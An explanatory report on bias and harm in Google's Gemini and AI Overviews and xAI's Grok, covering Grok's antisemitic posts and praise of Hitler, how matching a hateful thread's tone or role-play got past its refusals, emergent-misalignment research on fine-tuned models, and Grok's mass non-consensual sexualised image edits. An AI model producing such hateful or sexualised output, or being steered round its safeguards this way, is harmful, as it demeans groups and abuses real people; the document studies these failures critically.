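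The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was harsher in a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public, calling the biased responses "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

Pausing images of people stopped the harm immediately, but it also blocked ordinary requests, such as football players or dog walkers, which Gemini had presumably been handling well. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, and Google restored it later in 2024 with a newer model. A useful test would need both prompts that leave race unspecified and prompts that specify or imply it, because the tuning that caused the problem would have scored well on the first kind alone.

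### Critics of too much correction and too little

Pirate Wires' *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic* argues that Google feared a hypothetical bias in its model and countered it by adding a racist one. The complaint about the refusals is justified, because a generator that draws Black people on request but not white people treats requests unequally by race. But the bias Google feared was real. Phan cites a study which found that image models mostly produced people who looked white and male, especially when asked for people in authority. Google also had reason to worry about bias because its photo app had labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015.

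*The Gemini Incident Continues*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the press coverage, accusing The New York Times of presenting the images as unfair to people of colour when the generator was almost always avoiding white people. It adds that outsiders may never know how much of this Google intended. But both groups had grounds for complaint, because a picture of a Black Nazi can offend Black people and a refusal to draw a white family is unfair to the person who asked for one.

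Raghavan's examples suggest a reasonable rule for when an image generator should show people of different races. It should vary race when the user leaves it open and follow the request when the user specifies one. When the user specifies a time and place, the people should look as they did then and there, so nearly all German soldiers in 1943 should be white.

The first part of this rule is hard to apply. Suppose 10% of a country's doctors belong to a minority, and an image generator returns four pictures of doctors per reply. If it matched the true proportion, about two-thirds of its replies would include no minority doctors (0.9⁴ ≈ 66%). If it included one in every reply, at least 25% of the doctors it showed would belong to the minority, compared with 10% in reality. A teacher who wants to show what the profession looks like may prefer the first policy, while a user who sees only one reply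 may prefer the second. As with Google's image search for "CEO", accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them.

### Warnings about being alone with an African

In 2024 Raghavan advised users to use Google Search for reliable information, since it used separate systems. By August 2026 many searches opened with an AI Overview, a summary that a version of Gemini writes using web pages the search engine finds.

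A Reddit user noticed that some of these summaries presented ordinary groups of people as dangerous. On 20 August, Tangermann and Christian (2026) reported getting similar results in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the answer included advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. It added that being alone with someone is only a concern if you feel threatened, but then repeated the emergency advice.

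Others soon tried searches about more groups. The search researcher Mitra (2026) compared results for three religions in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* reports on screenshots that users shared. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) describes a video of two searches in French that the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted on 23 August. *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026) covers AI Mode, a related Google feature, and *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) summarises results from several outlets.

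| Reported by | Drew a safety warning | Did not draw the same warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tangermann and Christian | African, Indian | Briton |
| Mitra | Muslim | Christian, Hindu |
| Islam Channel | Muslim | Israeli |
| Saliou | Algerian | Italian |
| *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* | Moroccan | Spaniard |
| Hajdari | Somali | Norwegian, Haitian |

The answer about a Briton suggested making tea. The one about an Italian recommended enjoying Italian charm but also told the user to trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. The answer about an Algerian gave the police number in its second sentence. The one about a Haitian said that nationality makes no difference, which would have been a good reply to all of these searches.

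A single pair of searches is weak evidence because answers can vary even when the question is the same. Mitra points out that they probably depend on the user's location and the time, and that Google may pick at random from several likely answers. Common Sense Media's *Google’s AI Search is failing kids* found that repeating one history question produced materially different answers 43% of the time. People are also more likely to post a shocking answer than a dull one.

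Still, several testers found the same pattern in two languages, so chance probably does not explain all of it. An evaluator could measure the bias properly by running each search 50 times from the same place. If "Algerian" produced a warning 40 times and "Italian" only five, chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

### The word "alone"

According to *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026), Google told Futurism, which published Tangermann and Christian's report, that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. This may explain why the warnings appeared, since a search engine should offer help to someone alone with an attacker, but the searches about Britons and Italians contained the same word, so it can't explain why the warnings differed.

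The web pages behind each answer may explain this. There are presumably many pages about the charm of Italian men or British tea, so the model had something else to write about. Where it found nothing suitable, it may have given the safety advice instead. This would fit the fact that a search about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, still drew the warning after the answers about nationalities had become neutral.

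Another explanation is that the model had learned to associate some groups with danger. Saliou tested the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude, and all three gave more favourable answers about the Western nationalities she tried than about several African ones. All three also presented Roma as dangerous, which she attributes to widespread prejudice against them. Only Gemini answered the bare statement. She had to rephrase it as a question for ChatGPT and Claude, whose answers can't be due to a flag in Google Search. In *Never tell an AI you’re from Naples* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), a tester of AI systems similarly says that such models inevitably mirror prejudices in their training data.

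Both explanations are inferences, and both could be true. Searching for invented nationalities would help distinguish them. If an invented nationality drew the warning as often as "Algerian" did, the fallback would be the more likely cause. Fewer warnings would suggest prejudice about Algerians, either in the model or in the pages it used.

### What Google changed

Google replied on X on 20 August that the results were "not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It said that answers varied with the exact search and that the problem was not specific to any one group. Many groups did draw warnings, but most of those that did in the published tests were African, South Asian or Muslim.

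Drecksler reports that the answers about nationalities became neutral after Futurism contacted Google. The French and Moroccan examples appeared several days later, so the first changes may not have covered French, although some of those searches could have been made earlier. According to Hajdari, HuffPost found by 26 August that the same searches instead returned generic answers or a request for more context.

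The problem may have come back in Russian. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported that Google's answer about a Belarusian suggested having a pleasant time together, while its answer about an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people in the Caucasus, suggested assessing the threat and finding a crowded place. The outlet receives money from the Russian government, and one article can't show how common such answers were. If the report is accurate, Google had corrected particular searches but not the underlying fault.

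### When the answer should stay the same

The picture of the German soldiers should have reflected the time and place in the request, but the advice to the person alone with an Algerian should not have depended on nationality.

A difference in crime rates between groups would not necessarily make different warnings accurate. If one person in 10,000 from one group would attack a stranger, and three in 10,000 from another, a warning about everyone in the second group would be wrong 9,997 times out of 10,000. That threefold difference is much too small to justify telling users to call the police about one group and offer tea to the other. Something about the situation, such as a threat or a locked door, would be a better reason for a warning.

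Even with equal treatment, Google could show emergency numbers to everyone who types "I'm alone with a" or only to people who mention danger. The first policy might help a frightened person who has time to type only a few words, but it would needlessly alarm many others. In August, Google chose something close to the second.

In July 2026, users pointed out that AI Overviews answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" differently from the same question about a Black doctor. Katie Miller, a former press secretary to the American vice president, called this "peak woke", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Google replied that the answer seemed to have drawn on particular web pages, that the problem did not affect all searches, and that the Gemini chatbot did not answer this way.

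Some difference between the answers may be reasonable, because a Black patient might want a Black doctor after facing discrimination in medicine, and a summary can accurately explain that. But the user does not give a reason, and a white patient might also have one that is not hostile. The advice on whether a patient may choose a doctor by race should therefore follow the same principle in both answers, even if the background facts differ.

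Google is largely responsible even for errors that its AI summaries take from web pages, because its software selects the pages and writes the summaries. Common Sense Media audited 2,100 citations in Google's AI answers and found that 29% led to sites such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, where anyone can post.

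## Grok's antisemitic and racist posts

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies in public. Google's AI summaries can repeat what strangers have posted online, but each one appears only to the person who searched. Musk launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning. Users of his social network, X, can tag @grok under a post, and it often replies there in under 450 characters, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Musk's rocket company SpaceX is now xAI's parent company, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026).

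*Asking Grok* (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges and found that 79.8% of requests to Grok came in existing threads. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, so most of Grok's replies reach few people. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) found that users often ask Grok to settle political arguments, where a biased or hateful reply does more harm than it would in a conversation about an uncontroversial topic.

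### Two changes to the system prompt

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found in its reasoning an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of doing so. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI and thought it would help. He wrote that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out. The instruction was not itself abusive, but the incident showed that one employee could change Grok's answers for every user.

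On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. One user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Czopek notes there is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers. According to the company's statement in VentureBeat, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

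xAI restored the earlier prompt, The Decoder (2025) reported. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok day and night. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, which the person responsible had bypassed, according to Neowin (2025). CNN asked whether the company had suspended or dismissed the "rogue employee" and got no reply.

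The same month, Grok wrote that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI did not clarify whether the unauthorised change had caused this too.

### Praise of Hitler on 8 July 2025

Musk objected to some of Grok's political answers, accusing it of "parroting legacy media" when it wrote that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the following days, the company added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

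On 8 July Grok responded to a troll account named Cindy Steinberg that had insulted children who died in the Texas floods. Grok wrote that people with surnames like that kept appearing in left-wing activism and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it replied, "Adolf Hitler, no question". Asked why, it recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps.

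Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust and that other users got it to write violent rape stories. Most of the harm came from demeaning groups of people, but some posts targeted individuals, including one that identified a woman in a screenshot as the owner of an X account that appears to have been unrelated to her.

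xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day, deleted many of the posts and stopped Grok's public replies. Users could still talk to it privately, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. On 12 July the company apologised and let Grok reply publicly again.

### What caused the July posts

Many people blamed the "politically incorrect" instruction. The timing fits, and Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that changes to a system prompt take effect quickly. The New York Times tested Grok's answers over this period. According to The Decoder, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, although Grok still leaned left on topics such as abortion.

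These tests are good evidence that a short instruction can shift Grok's politics, but a more conservative answer about government spending is very different from praise of Hitler. The instruction had also been in place for at least a day before the worst posts. The Decoder reported that Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, had a similar permission in its prompt. If that sentence were enough to make any version of Grok praise Hitler, such posts should have resumed almost immediately after public replies were restored.

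xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code behind @grok brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. The company ran experiments, including ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It blamed three instructions:

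- Tell it like it is, and don't be afraid to offend politically correct people.
- Understand the tone, context and language of a post, and reflect them in the reply.
- Reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

This account explains why the behaviour started so abruptly. But the statement omits how often Grok wrote hateful replies with and without each instruction, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was.

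Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That could explain the posts that neo-Nazi accounts provoked, but not the Nazi references Grok made without being asked. In any case, a developer can change how readily its chatbot complies.

Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget (*How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*) that he doubted one line in a prompt could explain the posts and that a change in training was more likely. He argued that a developer should prevent hateful replies through training or a separate detection model, and compared relying on the system prompt to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Messing spoke before xAI published its account, so his doubts concerned the "politically incorrect" line and not the three instructions above. His argument better explains why Grok was vulnerable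 than why the trouble began that night.

A later experiment supports part of his view. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt with the wording of the first two instructions that xAI blamed. They asked it eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. The prompt did not make the ordinary model hostile, but it strongly affected versions that the researchers had previously fine-tuned on harmful examples.

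The wording can therefore bring out hostility a model has already learned, but it does not create hostility in every model. The experiment does not refute xAI's account, because it used a different model and included no hateful thread to imitate.

### How a thread's tone can override a refusal

A language model reads its instructions and the conversation as one long text. An instruction to match the tone of a thread can therefore let strangers influence the reply:

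1. A user tags Grok, and the software collects the earlier posts in the thread, sometimes with search results.
2. The software adds this material to the system prompt, and the model predicts a suitable reply.
3. Preference training normally makes a refusal likely when a request is hateful. The instruction to match the tone favours a hateful reply if the thread is hateful.
4. Grok posts its reply, which becomes part of the thread that it reads the next time someone tags it.

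xAI described much the same process. It said the instruction led Grok to put earlier posts ahead of responding responsibly or refusing, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The reply about Hitler also repeated "every damn time" from Grok's earlier posts, which is what the fourth step would produce.

An instruction and a thread can be much more dangerous together than separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of writing a hateful reply, and that the instruction and a hateful thread each multiply the odds by 100. Either one alone raises the chance to about 1%, but both together raise it to about 50%. A developer who tested the instruction only on neutral questions would see the 1% rate and miss the 50% rate in hateful threads.

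Migliarini and colleagues studied about 1.1 million posts from March to October 2025 and found that Grok generally resisted direct abuse. But users could get around its safeguards by having it play a character or copy a style of speech, and removing xAI's faulty instructions would not prevent that.

### Emergent misalignment

If Messing was right to suspect Grok's training, the change may not have involved hateful text. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow harmful task can make it hostile in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

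Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of the test questions, or 65% when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble coding tasks.

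The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code paired with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a class. Neither set produced the broad hostility seen in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that an answer that secretly harms the user implies bad intentions, and that the model generalises from those. Giving a teacher the flawed example they asked for does not imply bad intentions.

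Other researchers have found the effect with training data other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports it in models trained on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on bad advice and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterward.

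Researchers disagree about why this happens. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this view, training on wrong advice about cars activates a villainous character that the model learned from its pretraining text.

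In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that fine-tuning on harmful data switches a model to a generally evil character. They compared the original model's internal activity on each test prompt with its activity on the harmful training data. The fine-tuned model tended to behave worse on prompts that were closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning advice into code, reduced the effect by about half on average.

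The dispute affects how developers test for safety. If there is one toxic persona, a developer might detect it by monitoring a single internal pattern, but if the effect depends on the training data, the developer has to test prompts that resemble that data.

Ordinary tests can miss this misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of harmless conversations and insecure code, with the code making up only 20% of the examples. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked it to format its answers like code. Further training on harmless examples helps but may not remove the effect completely. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment on their tests with about 200 such examples, but Dubiński and colleagues still found traces under the code-formatting prompt after 10,000.

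No evidence shows that emergent misalignment caused Grok's posts. Two weeks before the July update, Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training, and many replied with falsehoods. Nobody outside xAI has shown that the company trained Grok on those replies or that the replies made it hostile. The experiments show only that a training change could make a model much more likely to produce harmful output when given a bad prompt.

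### The fixes and the next failures

Grok 4 soon had problems too. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and answered with that. When they asked for its view on a contested subject, it searched for Musk's opinion. Willison reported that xAI changed the prompt again to require independent analysis. The prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also includes an instruction to reject Grok's own earlier vulgar posts if they appear in search results.

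In March 2026, users began asking Grok to make "vulgar" comments without holding back. Grok responded with profane, racist posts about Islam and Hinduism, according to *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026). Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. X deleted posts that Sky News had flagged. An X executive told British MPs that some of the responses were unacceptable and that engineers were investigating, Vibe 107.6 reported.

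Comparing each fix with what happened next gives a mixed record:

| Fix | First used | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a prompt change | February 2025 | Ended that fault, but another unauthorised change followed in May |
| Publishing system prompts | May 2025 | Reporters noticed the "politically incorrect" line by 7 July, but xAI kept it until the outburst |
| Reviewing prompt changes | May 2025 | Old instructions returned in July through a code update |
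| Monitoring day and night | May 2025 | The faulty update stayed live for 16 hours in July |
| Deleting posts | July 2025 | Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" meme in a web search |
| Pausing public replies | July 2025 | Stopped the public posts, but only until Grok returned |
| Removing the blamed instructions | July 2025 | Users got offensive posts in 2026 by asking for vulgarity |
| Blocking hate speech before posting | July 2025 | Racist posts about religions still appeared in 2026 |
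| Releasing a new model | July 2025 | Grok 4 sought out Musk's opinions and later wrote the vulgar posts or was replaced by a version that did |

Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see some changes and test their wording. But if a code update adds old instructions separately, as xAI's account implies, the published prompt may not show them. The prompts also don't show how Grok was trained, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods.

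Checking Grok's replies before it posts them should be more reliable than using a prompt, because a check can catch hateful text whatever caused the model to write it. xAI announced such a check in July 2025. A filter that looks only for hatred of protected groups could miss the lies about Hillsborough, since football fans are not a protected group, but it should have caught the racist posts about Islam and Hinduism. Sky News found that Grok did not reply to some requests for vulgar comments, which may mean that xAI had blocked certain words. Users may be able to avoid such a block by choosing different words, as with Zo's blacklist.

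### Grok and its rivals

In January 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism*, a comparison of six chatbots. It covered more than 25,000 conversations held between August and October 2025, including direct questions, longer discussions, document summaries and images. Human and AI evaluators scored how well each model recognised and countered hateful or extremist ideas.

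Grok scored lowest on the ADL's index of how well AI models counter antisemitism, with 21 points out of 100, and Claude scored highest with 80, Tom's Guide reported. ChatGPT scored 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49 and Llama 31, according to Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* (2026). The overall score combines results on anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist material, so it depends partly on what the ADL counts as antisemitic criticism of Zionism. It measures how well a model challenges such ideas, not how often it praises Hitler unprompted.

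Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested whether chatbots change their answers to suit the user's politics. He ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. In each, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity, asked about one of five topics, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On Nazism and climate change, five of the systems kept the same position for every user. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. On abortion, it adapted its answers to conservatives but gave liberals centrist ones.

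Timoneda also compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3. The older version had accommodated liberals on abortion as well, so a result for one release may not hold for the next. Neither his test nor ADL's reproduced the conditions of July 2025, when Grok was replying in public threads full of other people's posts. An evaluator could reproduce them by giving each new version the same question after a friendly thread and after a hateful one, and comparing the replies.

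## Grok's sexualised images of real people

In December 2025, xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok, and that month X users began using it to undress people in photographs. Users could ask for an altered version of someone's picture, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread. Many showed women in underwear or sexual poses, and some showed children.

Shelby and colleagues would class this as a harm between people, because one person uses the system to hurt another, who may never have used it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites earlier interviews with 75 people about sexual image abuse. According to those interviews, victims suffered isolation and a rupture in their social lives as well as immediate distress.

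### How the edits reached the public

xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot. Requests to Grok on X surged after 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

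Tools for making such pictures already existed, but Fontana and colleagues point out that using them took four separate steps:

1. Find a tool, usually a specialised app or website.
2. Obtain a photograph of the person and upload it.
3. Generate the picture in private.
4. Post it somewhere that other people would see it.

Each step took some effort, and someone who made a picture in private could still decide not to share it. On X, the photograph was often already in the thread, a user only had to tag Grok, and Grok published whatever it generated. The person in the photograph could see the result. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a generated picture of herself.

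Combining image generation and publishing also gave the operator more control. A website that hosts a fake picture usually receives only the finished image, but X and xAI had the original photograph, the request and the result, and could have checked all three before publishing anything.

### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.62 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH used an OpenAI model to assess whether each image was sexualised and whether it showed a minor, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). People then checked the images the model had flagged as showing children.

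The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 of children. CCDH assumed that the other images had the same mix:

- 12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images
- 101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

The first estimate has a small sampling error of about 30,000 images either way. The second has a proportionally larger error because it rests on only 101 images, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. It could also be higher, because the manual check removed false alarms but could not find images of children that the model had missed.

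CCDH's definition of "sexualised" matters more than sampling error in interpreting its figure of 3 million images. The figure is not a count of victims, because the definition included people in swimwear or underwear and some adults may have asked for pictures of themselves. CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without consent, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026).

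Conger and colleagues reached a lower figure in a separate, narrower estimate for The New York Times. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 of Grok's images, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

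### xAI's responses in January 2026

The company responded in stages over about two weeks:

| Date | Response | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| By 3 January | A post on Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes | Users could still edit images |
| Early January | X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated like someone who uploaded it | Punishment would come only after Grok had posted the image |
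| 8 or 9 January | X limited Grok's image generation and editing on the platform to paying users | Paying users could continue |
| 14 January | X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Grok's separate app and website |

The apology post is weak evidence of what the company was doing, because a chatbot can write an apology that no employee has approved. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the post to Grok itself.

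Conger and colleagues date the third response, the limit to paying users, to 8 January, while Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* dates it to 9 January. X described the limit as an extra layer of protection for women and children, according to Rediff's *X blocks Grok from creating explicit images after complaints* (2026). Payment details may make abusive users easier to identify. Virginia later argued in a lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

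By 14 January, California had opened an investigation and several countries had blocked Grok or begun their own inquiries. That day, X promised to stop users from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear wherever such images are illegal, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

Conger and colleagues found that the number of images fell significantly after X restricted the feature to paying users, and that after 14 January Grok largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis. It still put women in some other revealing clothes, and its app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. None of these measures removed pictures that Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public.

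### What Grok still produced in February and March

Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after all these changes. Ten research accounts visited the page of Grok's replies at random times each day and saved the most recent ones, which gave an approximately random sample. The researchers kept the conversations in which Grok had generated an image. They used Qwen3.5, an open AI model, to flag sexualised images of real people that a user had explicitly requested, and one researcher checked every flagged case.

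| Stage | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Collected | 2,039,067 |
| Grok generated an image | 51,477 |
| The images were still available | 50,041 |
| Qwen3.5 flagged the conversation | 2,643 |
| The researcher confirmed it | 1,526 (3.05% of those available) |
| The user did not claim to be the person shown | 1,469 (2.94%) |

The last two rows give the study's range for how often Grok's image conversations produced non-consensual sexual images. The researchers could not ask about consent, so they inferred it from how users referred to the person in the picture. A user who writes "me" may be lying, and one who writes "her" may have permission, but most of the 1,469 cases probably lacked consent.

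The true share could be higher than 3%. The researchers tested Qwen3.5 on 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged, and concluded that it missed few cases. But if it had missed even one of the 100 unflagged conversations in the test, the same rate across the roughly 47,000 unflagged conversations in the full set would mean about 470 missed cases and a share of about 4%. A further 1,436 conversations had images that were no longer available. If X or the users had deleted those images because they were abusive, they would be missing from the study's count.

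Most of the confirmed cases involved editing a person's clothes. Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60.4% of cases, a sexualised outfit in 54.1%, and the removal of clothing or more nudity in 42.2%. Three-quarters of cases combined at least two kinds of edit. A filter that detects only explicit words or nudity would miss many of these cases, because a request to change someone's clothes can be harmless or abusive depending on the photograph and the result. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation and all its images before Grok posts anything.

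About 86% of the cases targeted one person. Of all the people targeted, 80.9% were feminine-presenting, a label that matched the researchers' own judgement 99.5% of the time. The study also classed 22.7% of targets as private individuals, 23.9% as celebrities and 25.1% as content creators, but these figures are much less reliable because the model assigned the right role only 52% of the time in a test. The researchers call the share of private individuals conservative, since the model may have put some in other categories. It may also have classed other people as private individuals, so the figure is better evidence that private people were often targeted than of how often.

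### Why the study cannot measure the fixes

CCDH's 65% and the later 3% measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that xAI fixed most of the problem. CCDH counted every sexualised image, including images of people in swimwear who may have consented, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one. Applying the second definition to January's images would have given a share lower than 65%, but nobody knows how much lower.

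A fair comparison needs a sample from before the changes, collected and labelled in the same way. Fontana and colleagues have no such sample and say they cannot tell whether the abuse increased, decreased or stayed the same. They asked X for data on Grok in late 2025 under the EU's rules for researchers, but X refused.

Even a matching sample could mislead, because the share of images that are abusive can stay the same while their number changes. If Grok had made 100,000 images a day before the changes and 10,000 a day after, with 3% abusive in both periods, the number of abusive images would have fallen from 3,000 a day to 300. The study also leaves out conversations in which Grok refused to make an image. If the January block had stopped nine out of ten abusive requests, the researchers would have seen only the one in ten that got through. X could resolve much of this uncertainty with its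 own records of requests, refusals and images.

The study shows that the block was incomplete. X had said it applied to all users, yet Grok produced these images throughout the period, with the daily share usually in the low single digits and once slightly above 6%. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a change to swimwear, the example X gave when it announced the block. The block may have worked well for bikinis and poorly for other clothing, or users may have lost interest in bikinis.

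### Whether users alone are responsible

xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames the people who misused Grok. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes a company statement from November that calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. The company said it had tightened protections promptly after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police.

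Users bear much of the blame, since they chose to ask for these pictures. Fontana and colleagues' data suggest that acting against accounts would help, as nine of the 839 users were responsible for about a fifth of the 1,526 confirmed cases. But if X had banned every user after their first confirmed case, 839 of the cases, or 55%, would still have happened, because a ban can't protect the first person a user targets.

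xAI also decided what Grok would agree to do. Virginia alleges that most major AI developers design their products to refuse sexualised images, and that xAI declined to do so, told Grok in its system prompt to "assume good intent" and advertised it as willing to answer "spicy" questions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

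xAI's software read the request, made the picture and published it from Grok's account. xAI therefore has a weaker case for blaming its customers than the maker of ordinary photo-editing software, which usually sees neither the request nor the picture. Judge Lin made a similar distinction between Workday and the maker of a spreadsheet. xAI could also have introduced the January restrictions before the launch.

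### Lawsuits and regulators

California's attorney general ordered xAI on 16 January to stop creating and distributing the images, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). A week later, 35 attorneys general demanded that the company also remove the remaining images, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

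Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia claims that X's January statements about its new safeguards were false or misleading, because users could still make sexualised images through Grok's app and website. It also alleges that the companies were slow to act when users openly shared ways around Grok's limits.

New Mexico filed an 83-page complaint on 1 December, as Willis (2026) reports in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), a summary of the state's press release, New Mexico alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of its residents, including children, and that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the companies. The state wants $5,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each of 50 images as a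 violation, the total would be only $250,000, so the state's request that the companies give up their profits may matter more. No court has yet ruled on these states' claims.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

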